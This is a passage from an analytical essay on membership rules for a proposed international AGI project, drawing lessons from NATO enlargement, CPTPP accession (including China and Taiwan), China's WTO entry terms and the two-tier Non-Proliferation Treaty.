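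Finland and Sweden had announced that they wanted to join NATO but were not yet covered by Article 5, a position that had proved dangerous for Georgia. But their wait was fairly short, much of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine, and individual members offered some protection in the meantime. Britain, for example, signed declarations with both countries in the week before they applied, promising to help if either was attacked. Both could also have withdrawn their applications and remained well-armed partners, so they had less to lose than a country that had given up its defences to qualify.

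### Ukraine in late 2026

Ukraine is still not a NATO member, more than 18 years after the Bucharest summit. NATO dropped the requirement for a Membership Action Plan in 2023, and in 2024 it called Ukraine's path to membership irreversible. President Trump then ruled membership out in August 2025.

Ukraine's NATO membership came up again during peace talks in November 2026. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) reports that American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of Donbas it still holds in return for membership. President Volodymyr Zelensky said they had made no concrete proposal. Russia rejected Ukrainian membership, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia rules out Ukraine joining NATO as peace talks continue*. Euronews' *Macron backs reopening 'the question' of Ukraine's NATO accession* (2026) reports that France's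 president favoured reconsidering the question. On 1 December, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, repeated that Ukraine's path to membership was irreversible but said that the 32 members had not agreed to admit it, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The main danger in such a trade would be the order of events. Ukraine could withdraw in weeks, and would then depend on 32 governments to ratify its entry. If one refused, Ukraine would have lost fortified land that it could retake only by fighting. A state that closes its AI programme before the core votes on its membership takes a similar risk.

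### Rules for observers and associates

An AGI project is not a military alliance and could not offer a defence guarantee like NATO's Article 5, but it can still give its associates some protection. A rival might hack an associate's data centres, restrict its trade or, in the worst case, threaten force. Protection should begin as soon as an associate is exposed to these risks. An observer that only receives safety findings needs little protection. An associate that has disclosed the location of its data centres should get warnings of planned attacks, help with repairs, and a written promise that members will not use their AI against it.

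If an applicant faces a military threat, individual members could guarantee its security until it joins, as Britain did for Finland and Sweden. If no member is willing, the core should not announce in advance that the applicant will join. Taiwan, which MacAskill's plan leaves out of the founding group, is the obvious example, since a public promise to admit it "eventually" could leave it worse off than no promise.

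Security audits and inspections are slow, so a state should complete them as an ordinary associate, before it applies for membership. The core can then admit it within weeks of deciding to, which leaves a rival little time to interfere. However, a rival may come to suspect every associate of being a future member.

To limit that suspicion, the project should separate lasting associates from candidates, as CERN does. A lasting associate could renew its status every five years without having to take further steps toward joining the core. The core would have to admit or refuse a candidate within a set period, perhaps 18 months. If it did neither, the candidacy would expire. The state would become an ordinary associate again, with all its earlier benefits, and would be released from any concession it had made only to gain entry. The common training ceiling would still apply. An expired candidacy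 might look like a victory for the rival, but the state would at least know its status and could make other plans.

The inspectors should tell an unready applicant which conditions it has met, and the members should separately tell it whether they are willing to admit it. NATO's leaders blurred the two at Bucharest when they promised membership to cover a disagreement among themselves. A notice might read: "You meet the conditions on chips and safety testing. You failed the security audit on two points and may repeat it from 1 March. The members have not agreed to admit you even if you pass." The applicant's government would not welcome this, but it could then judge whether the security repairs were worth making even without admission. The members should write "will join" only after they have voted to admit the applicant and set a date.

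They should also avoid conditions that a rival can make the applicant fail. If the project required a state to have had no serious security breach for two years, a rival could keep that state out by hacking it every 18 months. Inspectors could instead judge how quickly the state found and repaired any breach.

The rival also needs a status, one it could hold indefinitely without humiliation. Russia's place in the Partnership for Peace did not prevent later hostility, so an observer's seat alone is unlikely to do much. Also letting the rival check what each new associate adds to the project might help more. An associate that contributes safety testers would alarm the rival less than one that contributes a million chips, but only if the rival can tell which kind it is.

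## Deciding who admits newcomers, as the CPTPP must

An applicant can meet every published condition and still get no answer if the members never vote on its application. China and Taiwan have both waited since September 2021 for talks on joining the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The pact removes most tariffs between its members and sets common rules on matters such as investment and intellectual property. Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam signed it in 2018, a year after the United States pulled out of an earlier version. Britain is the only country that has joined since.

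### From request to entry

The CPTPP Commission's *Decision by the Commission* (2019) sets out six steps. Every member sits on the Commission.

1. The applicant sends a formal request to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's records.
2. The Commission decides by consensus whether to open talks, "within a reasonable period of time".
3. If it agrees, it sets up a working group of officials from every member. The applicant tells the group which of its laws it still has to change.
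4. Within 30 days of the group's first meeting, the applicant makes its market offers, which cover goods, services, investment and government contracts.
5. The working group and then the Commission approve the terms, again by consensus.
6. The applicant and all the members complete their own legal procedures, and the applicant joins 60 days later.

Newcomers to the CPTPP can negotiate access to their markets but not the rules. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) states in *CPTPP Accession* that the text of the agreement will not change for them.

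In 2023 the members added three tests, the Auckland Principles. CPTPP's *Vancouver statement* lists them as readiness to meet the pact's high standards, a record of keeping trade commitments, and recognition that decisions depend on consensus. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *A New Approach to Managing CPTPP Accessions* finds them unhelpful, since no applicant would admit to planning to fall short. The third is an even odder test, because it only reminds the applicant that the members may refuse for any reason.

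Britain applied in February 2021 and first met its working group that September. It signed in July 2023 and joined on 15 December 2024, more than 46 months after applying. Ratification took the last 17 months, and would have taken longer if all 11 members had needed to ratify first. Britain's accession terms let it join with six ratifications once 15 months had passed since signing, so it entered before Canada and Mexico had finished.

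### Six days apart

China applied to join the CPTPP on 16 September 2021 and Taiwan on 22 September. Taiwan applied under its full World Trade Organization name, the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The CPTPP's rules let any "State or separate customs territory" apply. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and publicly opposes its bid.

The order of entry matters when decisions need consensus. Whichever of China and Taiwan joined the CPTPP first could veto the other. Opening talks with either would therefore look like taking sides, and the members have not done so.

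The rules make it easy to leave an application undecided. A decision on whether to open talks must be public, but if the members can't reach consensus, there is no decision to publish. The applicant may go on consulting them, and they may return to the question whenever they like. Nobody has to refuse the applicant, give reasons or reveal who objected. When the Commission met in Auckland in 2023, its chair said there was no timeframe for decisions on future members, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

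Meanwhile, other applicants have overtaken them. The Commission opened talks with Costa Rica in November 2024. A year later in Melbourne, the CPTPP (2025) named four applicants as "in line with the Auckland Principles": Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia. It opened talks with Uruguay at once. The other three first held preparatory discussions, a new step that, according to the CPTPP's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Expansion, Implementation, and Cooperation* (2026), did not "constitute, guarantee, or preclude" accession talks. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that the Commission agreed on 27 November 2026 to set up working groups for all three. Indonesia had applied about three years after Taiwan, and the other two later still.

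Taiwan's foreign minister told parliament in October 2026 that some members had privately blamed the "China factor" for holding up Taiwan's bid to join the CPTPP. SETN's *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP*, a Taiwanese report on an article in Japan's *Mainichi* newspaper, also quotes Tsuyoshi Kawase, a Japanese professor of trade law. Kawase thinks Taiwan fully meets the conditions, despite open questions about access to its farm and service markets, and asks who could qualify if Taiwan doesn't. Southeast Asian members that trade heavily with China may fear its reaction.

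Michael Reilly, a former British representative in Taipei, gives a less flattering explanation in Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP 專家：爭取海外支持也需確保國內共識* (2026). He says members have more urgent business and trade too little with Taiwan to justify risking Chinese retaliation. They may also wonder whether Taiwan would still want to join after a change of government. Costa Rica gave them reason to worry when it concluded its talks in May 2026 but shelved the agreement in October after protests from farmers and other producers. La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión* reproduces the government's letter telling the 12 members that it would not sign.

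Limited capacity explains part of the delay. The pact has no permanent secretariat, and Hinrich Foundation's *Joining the CPTPP* criticises it for handling applicants one at a time. Ecuador, which has no comparable dispute with anyone, applied in December 2021 and is also still waiting. But since members can open three sets of talks in one day, they probably have the capacity for a fourth.

Silence has some advantages for both the members and the applicants. A formal refusal might provoke China and would be hard to reverse, whereas silence lets China and Taiwan keep preparing. By early 2022 China was planning to try out some of the pact's rules in its free-trade zones, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s CPTPP trade-pact aspirations bring vows for reform*. Taiwan has worked on its labour and environmental standards. Those reforms are useful even if neither applicant is admitted.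 But an applicant to an AGI project that was holding back its own AI programme would lose ground every month it waited.

### Friends first

The political scientist Christina Davis argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that many international organisations choose members as social clubs do, favouring friends and keeping out rivals. They often give an applicant's foreign policy more weight than its merits. Davis gathered the membership provisions of more than 300 organisations and found this kind of selection even in bodies that claim to be universal or purely technical.

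In an earlier article, *The Forces of Attraction* (2021), Davis and Tyler Pratt studied 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014 and estimated that geopolitical alignment accounted for nearly half of membership decisions. They measured alignment by ties such as defence alliances and similar foreign-policy positions. Their statistical model treats each decision as following either an economic or a geopolitical explanation, and estimates how many fit each one better.

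Membership also depends on who wants to join, and states may prefer organisations full of their allies, so this result does not mean that members turn away half of all qualified applicants. Allies also tend to have similar laws and to trade with one another, though the model is meant to separate these influences. Taiwan fits the pattern only partly, because it is on good terms with Japan, Australia and Britain, but admission requires consensus, so they can't bring it in if another member is afraid of China.

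Choosing members politically can be sensible. Communist Poland joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1967, though strict criteria would have kept it out. Cutting tariffs means little when the state decides what to import, so Poland instead promised to increase its imports from the other members by 7% a year. Western governments hoped that trade would loosen its ties to Moscow. An AGI project might also want to use political judgment to refuse a state that passes every inspection but is threatening to invade a member.

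The drawback is that applicants lose their reason to comply. Under the earlier formula for EU applicants, complying is worthwhile only if (p − q) × R > C. Suppose friends get in 90% of the time if they comply (p) and 80% if they don't (q), and rivals 10% and 5%. With a reward (R) of 10, complying is worth 1 to a friend and 0.5 to a rival, which is too little for either to close a data centre.

### Four rules for an AGI project

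Suppose a project has 12 members with equal votes, and inspectors can give a final answer on an applicant within 240 days, as in the model clause above.

| Rule | Who can keep a rival out | Who can be captured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | Any one member, by a rival that wants a third state kept out | Almost four years for Britain; no limit in a disputed case |
| Two-thirds must approve | Any five members | A group of five that depends on one powerful state | About a year with a deadline for the vote; longer if parliaments must ratify |
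| Automatic entry after certification | No member; only the inspectors, if it fails | The inspectors, or whoever appoints and pays them | About eight months |
| Entry unless two-thirds object | Any eight members | Five members, who can let a rival in by staying silent | About ten months, with 60 days for objections |

The rules differ most when members would rather not take a position. Suppose that, of twelve members, three want to admit an applicant, two oppose it and seven keep quiet because they fear a powerful neighbour. Under unanimity, the two opponents keep the applicant out. Under the two-thirds rule it also fails, because it has only three of the eight votes it needs. If entry is the default, it gets in, since only two members object.

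Unanimity gives the core the best protection against admitting a rival, but it also gives the rival an easy way to keep other states out. China can keep Taiwan out of the CPTPP by making just one member too worried to approve it. Each newcomer also gets a veto over later applicants, so admission becomes harder as the organisation grows. Admission may be slow even for a welcome applicant. South Korea's president called joining the CPTPP "unavoidable" in October 2026 but expected no final deal before his term ends in June 2030, according to Korea Pro's *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable* (2026).

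A two-thirds vote prevents a single member from vetoing an applicant and still lets members use their judgment. It works less well if one founder dominates. Under weighted votes like those in Intelsat for AGI, the United States could block an applicant by itself.

Certification gives applicants the clearest reason to comply if the certificate leads to entry. In 2011 the European Commission judged that Bulgaria and Romania met the technical conditions for joining Schengen, but the decision required unanimity, and a few governments kept them from joining fully until January 2025. If the certificate guarantees entry, applicants will put pressure on the people who issue it. The World Bank used to rank countries by ease of doing business. In 2021 investigators hired by the bank concluded that its staff had altered data to improve China's position, under pressure from senior management, while the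 bank was seeking more capital from its members. Inspectors who could make China a voting member of an AGI project would face much more pressure. Fixed budgets, long single terms and a panel drawn from several membership tiers would help them resist it.

Forethought's draft treaty makes entry the default, because refusing a willing investor takes two-thirds of the votes. The World Trade Organization goes further with rulings in trade disputes, which take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Making entry the default protects a small applicant from a powerful enemy. It also helps a powerful applicant, since few members will want to publicly object to a country like China. A secret ballot would protect objectors from retaliation, but the applicant would not learn who had objected or why.

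Each tier can have its own admission rule. Observers could enter automatically after certification, since they receive little that can leak. Associates could enter unless two-thirds object. Two-thirds should have to approve later members, because they get votes, which are hard to take back. Unanimity makes sense only for deciding who may hold a copy of the weights, since a single leak is permanent. For every tier, the treaty should replace "a reasonable period of time" with a number of days. If the members have not voted by then, the chair should have to call a vote and publish the result.

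### Taiwan and contested statehood

An AGI project could not put off the question of Taiwan as easily as a trade pact can. Any register of AI chips would have to begin in Taiwan because of TSMC's factories. Those factories also weaken Reilly's argument about trade, because access to their chips might be worth a quarrel with Beijing. Even so, Intelsat for AGI leaves Taiwan out of the founding group.

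The founders could start by allowing applicants that are not states. A clause might read: "Any state, or any authority that independently regulates the chip factories and data centres in its territory, may apply. Membership does not affect any party's position on sovereignty." Without the word "independently", China might add votes by entering its own regions as members, since Hong Kong already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory. A practical test of independence is whether the authority can admit inspectors without another government's permission. Taiwan would pass, though Beijing might object to the test for that reason.

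The founders must also decide the order of entry. The University of Alberta's *Balancing challenge with opportunity* raises the idea of inviting China into CPTPP talks on condition that talks with Taiwan begin at the same time. The World Trade Organization paired the approvals as well in 2001, when ministers approved China's terms on 10 November and Taiwan's the next day. Pairing avoids a choice between the two applicants, but it lets either delay the other by negotiating slowly. An AGI project could instead admit each when it is ready and bar the first to join from voting on the other's application. Since China might still press other members to vote against Taiwan, this works best if no single member can block an admission.

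A member can keep obstructing a rival after both have joined. China and Taiwan both belong to APEC, a forum for Pacific economies. Focus Taiwan's *China delayed Taiwan's 1st major APEC fund in 10 years* (2026) reports a Taiwanese diplomat's complaint that China held up a healthcare fund for months before Taiwan could establish it. The project should decide routine matters, such as who hosts a safety programme, by simple majority so that no single member can block them.

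If the members still wouldn't admit Taiwan, they could deal with it through an agency that has no diplomatic status. The United States has done this since 1979 through the American Institute in Taiwan, which is legally a private non-profit body. The project could get Taiwan's chip records that way, and Taiwan would take on a member's duties without a vote. Taiwan could reasonably ask for a lot in return, such as places on the inspectorate and a guaranteed share of computing time, and it could withhold the records until it got them.

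## Binding a rival on entry, as the WTO did with China

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001, more than 15 years after it first asked to enter the world trading system. It was a one-party state with a partly planned economy, and many politicians in the countries that admitted it saw it as a future rival. The members tried to limit the risk through the terms of entry, several of which applied only to China. An AGI project that admitted China would have to make similar choices with more at stake.

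### Fifteen years of talks

China was a founding party to GATT, the WTO's predecessor, in 1947. The Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after losing the civil war and fleeing to Taiwan. Beijing never accepted the withdrawal as valid, so on 10 July 1986 it asked to resume China's old membership.

The talks were slow at first because China, like communist Poland before it, still planned much of its economy. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Western governments let the talks stall. They picked up again once the Communist Party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal in 1992. China hoped to finish before the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, but missed the date and had to apply to the new body. Joining now required more commitments, because the WTO's rules also covered services and intellectual property.

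Politics in Washington caused further delay. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji brought a generous offer, which President Clinton turned down because he feared opposition in Congress. A month later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two governments signed a deal that November.

WTO applicants negotiate on two tracks. A working party of members drafts the rules the applicant must follow, while any member that wants better access to the applicant's market bargains with it separately. Thirty-seven members did so with China. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a country must give every member the best terms it gives any of them. If Japan had settled for a 30% tariff on cars, Canada for 28% and the EU for 25%, all members would have got 25%. The final schedule therefore combined the toughest terms any member had won on each product, and China could not know how much it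 would have to concede in total until it had closed the last deal.

The final disputes were narrow. The US trade representative's *U.S. and China Reach Consensus on China's Accession to WTO* (2001) announced on 9 June that the two countries had settled their remaining differences. One was over farm subsidies, which China agreed to cap at 8.5% of the value of production, between the 5% allowed to rich countries and the 10% allowed to developing ones. The EU settled its remaining issues with China on 20 June, according to the European Commission's *EU and China hail finalisation of bilateral deal* (2001).

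The United States gained lower Chinese tariffs, access to markets such as insurance and banking, and special defences against Chinese exports. It barely had to cut its own tariffs, because Chinese goods already paid its normal rates. But Congress could revoke those rates every year, which would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 4% to more than 30%. In 2000 Congress voted to make the normal rates permanent once China joined, so companies could move production to China without risking that increase. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott later linked the change to a steep fall in American factory jobs.

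### Terms for China alone

The terms are in a protocol attached to the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). Some are market-opening duties that go beyond those of existing members. China may enforce only trade rules that it has published, and must answer questions about them, normally within 30 days. It had to let all its companies import and export all but a few products within three years. It must let markets set most prices, and it may not require technology transfer as a condition of import licences. It also gave up export taxes on all but a list of named products, although ordinary WTO rules allow them. None of these duties has an expiry date.

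The special defences against China were temporary.

| Term | What it let other members do | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping method (Section 15) | Ignore Chinese prices and costs unless the producers proved that market conditions prevailed in their industry | 11 December 2016 for the main provision |
| Special safeguard (Section 16) | Limit a surge of Chinese goods if 60 days of talks failed | 11 December 2013 |
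| Textile safeguard, from the working party's report | Cap the growth of Chinese textile imports | 31 December 2008 |
| Yearly reviews (Section 18) | Question China about its compliance | Eight yearly reviews, then a last one in 2011 |

The special safeguard was easier to use than the ordinary one, which requires proof of "serious" injury and normally applies to imports from every country, but the United States used it only once, against tyres in 2009. The reviews achieved little because China considered them discriminatory and often declined to answer in writing.

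The dumping method mattered most. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually its price at home, and the importing country may add a duty to close the gap. Suppose a Chinese bicycle sells for $105 in China and $100 abroad. The dumping margin is

(105 − 100) ÷ 100 = 5%

If investigators reject the Chinese price as distorted by the state and instead use a cost of $150 from another country, the margin becomes

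(150 − 100) ÷ 100 = 50%

Using the lower figure may miss real subsidies, such as cheap steel from a state-owned mill, while using the higher one may penalize an efficient factory for another country's costs.

Section 15 set an end date for the provision that let importers ignore Chinese prices, but specified no replacement. The surrounding text, which mentions both Chinese prices and other methods, stayed in force. China argued that importers no longer had a legal basis for using anything but Chinese prices. Its opponents replied that only the burden of proof had shifted, so an importer could still use another method if it showed that the state distorted prices. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, a trade-law article from before the deadline, finds nothing in the text that would automatically make China a market economy.

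China opened cases against the United States and the EU on 12 December 2016, the day after the provision expired. It pursued only the case against the EU, then asked the panel to suspend work in 2019, reportedly after a confidential draft ruling had gone against it. The case lapsed a year later without a published ruling, which left the legal effect of the expiry unsettled. The EU had meanwhile changed its law so that investigators may set aside any country's prices if the state significantly distorts them, and the United States still treats China as a non-market economy.

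### What China changed

China's average tariff was about 43% in 1992 and 15% in 2001. Sputnik's *中国副总理：近年来中国关税总水平已降至7.3%* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang put it at 7.3% in November 2026, close to the average in developed countries. More than three-quarters of the fall since 1992 therefore came before China joined the WTO. The prospect of entry probably contributed, but China was also opening its economy because its exporters needed cheap imported parts.

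China also reformed its laws extensively. By the Chinese government's count, the central government reviewed more than 2,300 laws and regulations after entry, and local governments reviewed 190,000.

When China has lost a dispute, it has usually changed the measure at issue, though often late and narrowly. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan challenged its quotas and taxes on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China argued that the limits protected the environment. The judges held that the usual environmental exception did not cover China's special promise on export taxes, so it had fewer defences than another member would have had. China removed the restrictions in 2015. Ten years later it restricted rare earth exports again, requiring licences that it justified on security grounds.

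Wu (2016), in *The “China, Inc.” Challenge to Global Trade Governance*, counts more than 40 WTO disputes between China and other powerful economies within a decade. Wu is less optimistic than the many people who took these disputes as proof that law could manage the rivalry, because they provide little evidence about practices the rules fail to reach. The negotiators of China's entry largely did not foresee how its economic structure would develop. In 2003, for example, China created a single agency to hold the state's shares in its largest industrial companies, while the Communist Party kept its influence over their top appointments. WTO limits on subsidies cover support from a government or a "public body". In 2011 the WTO's judges decided that majority state ownership alone does not make a company a public body, which made cheap inputs from state-owned suppliers harder to challenge.

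Mavroidis and Sapir (2021), in *All the Tea in China*, put more weight on size. Other members also have state-owned companies, but none has had both as much state involvement and as large an economy. In their book *China and the WTO* (2021), they argue that pressure from the United States alone will not work and that new WTO rules could induce China to cooperate. According to a review by Gao (2022), also titled *China and the WTO*, they would borrow from newer agreements such as the CPTPP, which China has applied to join. In *WTO Reform and China* (2021), however, Gao argues that most of the difficulties people associate with China are not new.

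### Success, failure or the wrong terms

Chinese and American officials now give almost opposite accounts of China's WTO membership. At a 25th-anniversary event in Geneva in November 2026, the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang said that China had used its entry to deepen reform at home, as 焦 (2026) reports in *中国加入世贸组织25周年高级别对话会在日内瓦举行* for the state news agency Xinhua. The WTO's director-general called China a model for other developing members. A month earlier, a senior American trade official had accused China of keeping a non-market system and targeting whole industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

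China's defenders can point to the tariff cuts and the revised laws, but some of their other evidence is weaker. Global Times' *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, cites import growth of 23.6% in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 17.6% for exports. But China exports much more than it imports, so its surplus can widen even if imports grow faster.

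Better evidence suggests that strict entry terms can help the country that accepts them. Tang and Wei (2009), in *The value of making commitments externally*, studied growth and investment after countries joined GATT or the WTO, and tried to account for any prior differences between joiners and other countries. Incomes rose only where the accession procedure had been rigorous. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that commitments did more for growth in countries with weaker governance. A binding promise to outsiders may protect reforms that a government's domestic opponents would otherwise reverse. These findings support Li's account, but a country can grow without being restrained, and much of the American complaint is that China became rich and powerful without becoming a market economy.

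The other members had hoped for this. USTR's *Trade Policy Review of the People's Republic of China*, a statement from July 2024, says they expected the protocol to lead Beijing to embrace market principles. An earlier American report, described in FreightWaves' *USTR*, concluded that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry and that the terms had proved ineffective. But even if the terms failed, exclusion might not have worked better. Outside the WTO, China would still have had its factories and low wages, and the WTO's members would have had fewer legal means to challenge it.

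The conditions were probably the main mistake. China largely delivered what the members had specified, such as tariff rates and trading rights, but resisted the transformation they hoped would follow, which the protocol covered only in part. The special defences slowed imports without changing how the Chinese state ran its companies, and they expired on fixed dates. China's share of world goods exports grew from about 4% in 2001 to about 12% when the special safeguard ended.

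### Terms for a rival in an AGI project

A rival such as China should declare its chips, admit inspectors and pause any unapproved training above the common ceiling before it becomes a voting member, because the project could not repair the damage if the rival broke these promises later. At this stage, a pause is a fairer demand than closure, since the rival would keep its staff and data centres if the members then refused it entry. Other duties can follow entry on fixed dates if a breach would lose the project only money or time. These include paying the full subscription, opening contracts to foreign suppliers and amending ordinary AI laws to comply.

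Each condition should name an act that inspectors can check. A vague condition such as "a responsible approach to AI" would cause the same lasting disputes as "market economy". But specific rules are easier to evade through new organizational structures, as Wu's argument suggests. The training ceiling should therefore apply to all computing that a government owns, funds or can direct, whatever the company's legal form. Members would still need a chance each year to close unforeseen gaps in the rules.

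Penalties for breaking the rules after entry need to be faster and heavier than the WTO's. A member that loses a WTO case must end the breach, but normally owes nothing for past harm. If it gains 3 units a year from the breach and the case takes four years, it keeps 12. If it refuses to stop, the WTO can let the complainant raise tariffs against it, but only in proportion to the continuing harm. Since December 2019, a losing party has also been able to block a ruling by appealing it, because the United States has prevented new appointments to the appeals body, which now has no judges.

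An AGI project has better tools, since the core can cut off ongoing remote access, model updates and chip sales within days. The project would therefore keep leverage over members after they join, which the EU largely loses. Suspension should follow automatically when inspectors find a violation, subject to appeal. The yearly American vote on Chinese tariffs was a strong threat, but members of Congress tied it to human rights, weapons sales and other disputes, so China could not remove it through good conduct on trade. Even automatic suspension would fail against a member with a comparable model of its own, so a rival should not receive a copy of the weights on entry, and its frontier programme should stay under inspection.

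One-sided terms also give the rival a grievance, and it will look for breaches by the members that imposed them. China's commerce ministry now publishes its own reports on American compliance. In the 2025 edition, it urged Washington to drop its "reciprocal tariffs", according to CGTN (2025). In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China in a case about American energy tax credits, and USTR (2026) responded that existing WTO rules were inadequate to deal with excess industrial capacity. A founder that rejects rulings on the rules all members share will find it hard to enforce special duties on a newcomer.

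China accepted unequal terms because it badly wanted secure access to foreign markets, but a rival with its own frontier AI programme might refuse them. The founders could get much of the same protection by tying extra duties to size. For example, any member with more computing power than a million H100 chips might have to host resident inspectors. That rule would probably cover the United States and China from the start, and it would not lapse as a newcomer grew. A 12-year limit like the one on the special safeguard would not suit AI, because a member that doubled its computing power every year would have 4,096 times as much when the limit expired.

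## Setting duties for a lower tier, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did

China's special duties in the WTO applied to one newcomer, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, gives almost every country fewer rights than five others. Those five may keep nuclear weapons, and more than 180 states have promised never to have any. Belfield modelled his chip agreement on the NPT. The treaty is also the closest precedent for a project that would train AI models so large that anyone else would need its permission to train them.

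### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep them, but must not transfer them or help others make them | Must not make or acquire them |
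| Inspection (Article III) | None required | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Peaceful technology (Article IV) | Must help others develop it if they can | A right to develop it and to share in the "fullest possible exchange" |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate "in good faith" | The same |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each has a veto | A veto only while on the IAEA's board |

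The lower tier's duties are much more precise than the upper tier's. A new member without nuclear weapons must start negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. Article VI calls for talks on ending the arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted uranium but not whether the United States is negotiating in good faith.

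The NPT has an open door, since any state may join at any time, but it has no stages of membership. India exploded its first device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. To admit India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state, the members would have to amend the treaty, and any of the existing five could block the amendment.

The fixed date is unfair to latecomers, but it had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. A rule that gave the higher rank to any state with a successful test would have encouraged the behaviour the treaty was meant to prevent.

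Many governments disliked the terms from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained. According to the IAEA, India and Brazil abstained, as did France, which the treaty would place in the upper tier.

### The outsiders

India's stated objection to the treaty is its two tiers. The *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) still called for "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination" of nuclear weapons. India also had a military reason to stay out, because the treaty let China keep its weapons. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later.

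Pakistan tied its decision to India's and tested its own weapons in May 1998, weeks after India tested again. The United States had opposed the Pakistani programme, but it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary at the time, said that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux, *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017).

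Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, though most experts think it has had them since the late 1960s. The United States first tried to stop the programme, then settled for persuading Israel not to test or announce a bomb. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in the same forum, suspects that if Israel had mattered less to the United States, Washington would have pressed harder, for instance by making fighter jet sales depend on Israel joining the treaty.

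North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty doesn't require a departing state to return what it obtained as a member, so North Korea kept its reactor and the plutonium it had made there.

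South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. It is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it had built itself. But the treaty probably wasn't the main reason. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid and to the country's isolation. Membership gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone, and it accepted the lower tier with no prospect of moving up.

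Sweden is a better example of a state that the treaty persuaded. In 1963 its prime minister told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, uses this case to show how the treaty's terms alone could be enough to persuade a state. Sweden gained mainly from West Germany's promise not to build a bomb, rather than from anything the five nuclear powers gave it.

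### The exemption for India

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. That rule shut India out of most nuclear trade.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. The group's 45 governments adopted the decision by consensus, working from an American draft, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008). India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the group's export rules, and the group limited the new trade to civilian sites under IAEA inspection. But India chose which sites were civilian. It listed 14 of its 22 power reactors and kept the other eight, and its weapons, outside inspection.

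The prime minister's office celebrated the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The peace organisation WILPF condemned US pressure on six governments that openly opposed the deal.

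There was a case for the exemption. India was never going to disarm for the sake of buying uranium, and the deal brought more of its reactors under inspection. India had also been careful about exporting nuclear technology, unlike Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the exemption let India keep its weapons and still get the trade that Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programmes to get.

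A state deciding whether to join would want to know how long an exemption takes. Suppose it values nuclear trade at 3 a year and weapons at 2, and looks 50 years ahead. As a member it gets

50 × 3 = 150

If it stays out and is certain of an exemption after 34 years, as long as India waited after its first test, it gets

50 × 2 + 16 × 3 = 148

So waiting that long would not quite be justified even if the exemption were certain. If the wait were only ten years, a 42% chance of an exemption would be enough to justify it. An AGI project that exempted a hold-out after two years, because it needed the country's chips or electricity, would therefore do more damage than the suppliers did in 2008.

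Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal and didn't get one, though China sold it reactors. Other governments could learn from 2008 that waiting works for a large country that a great power wants as a partner.

### Does the treaty restrain its members?

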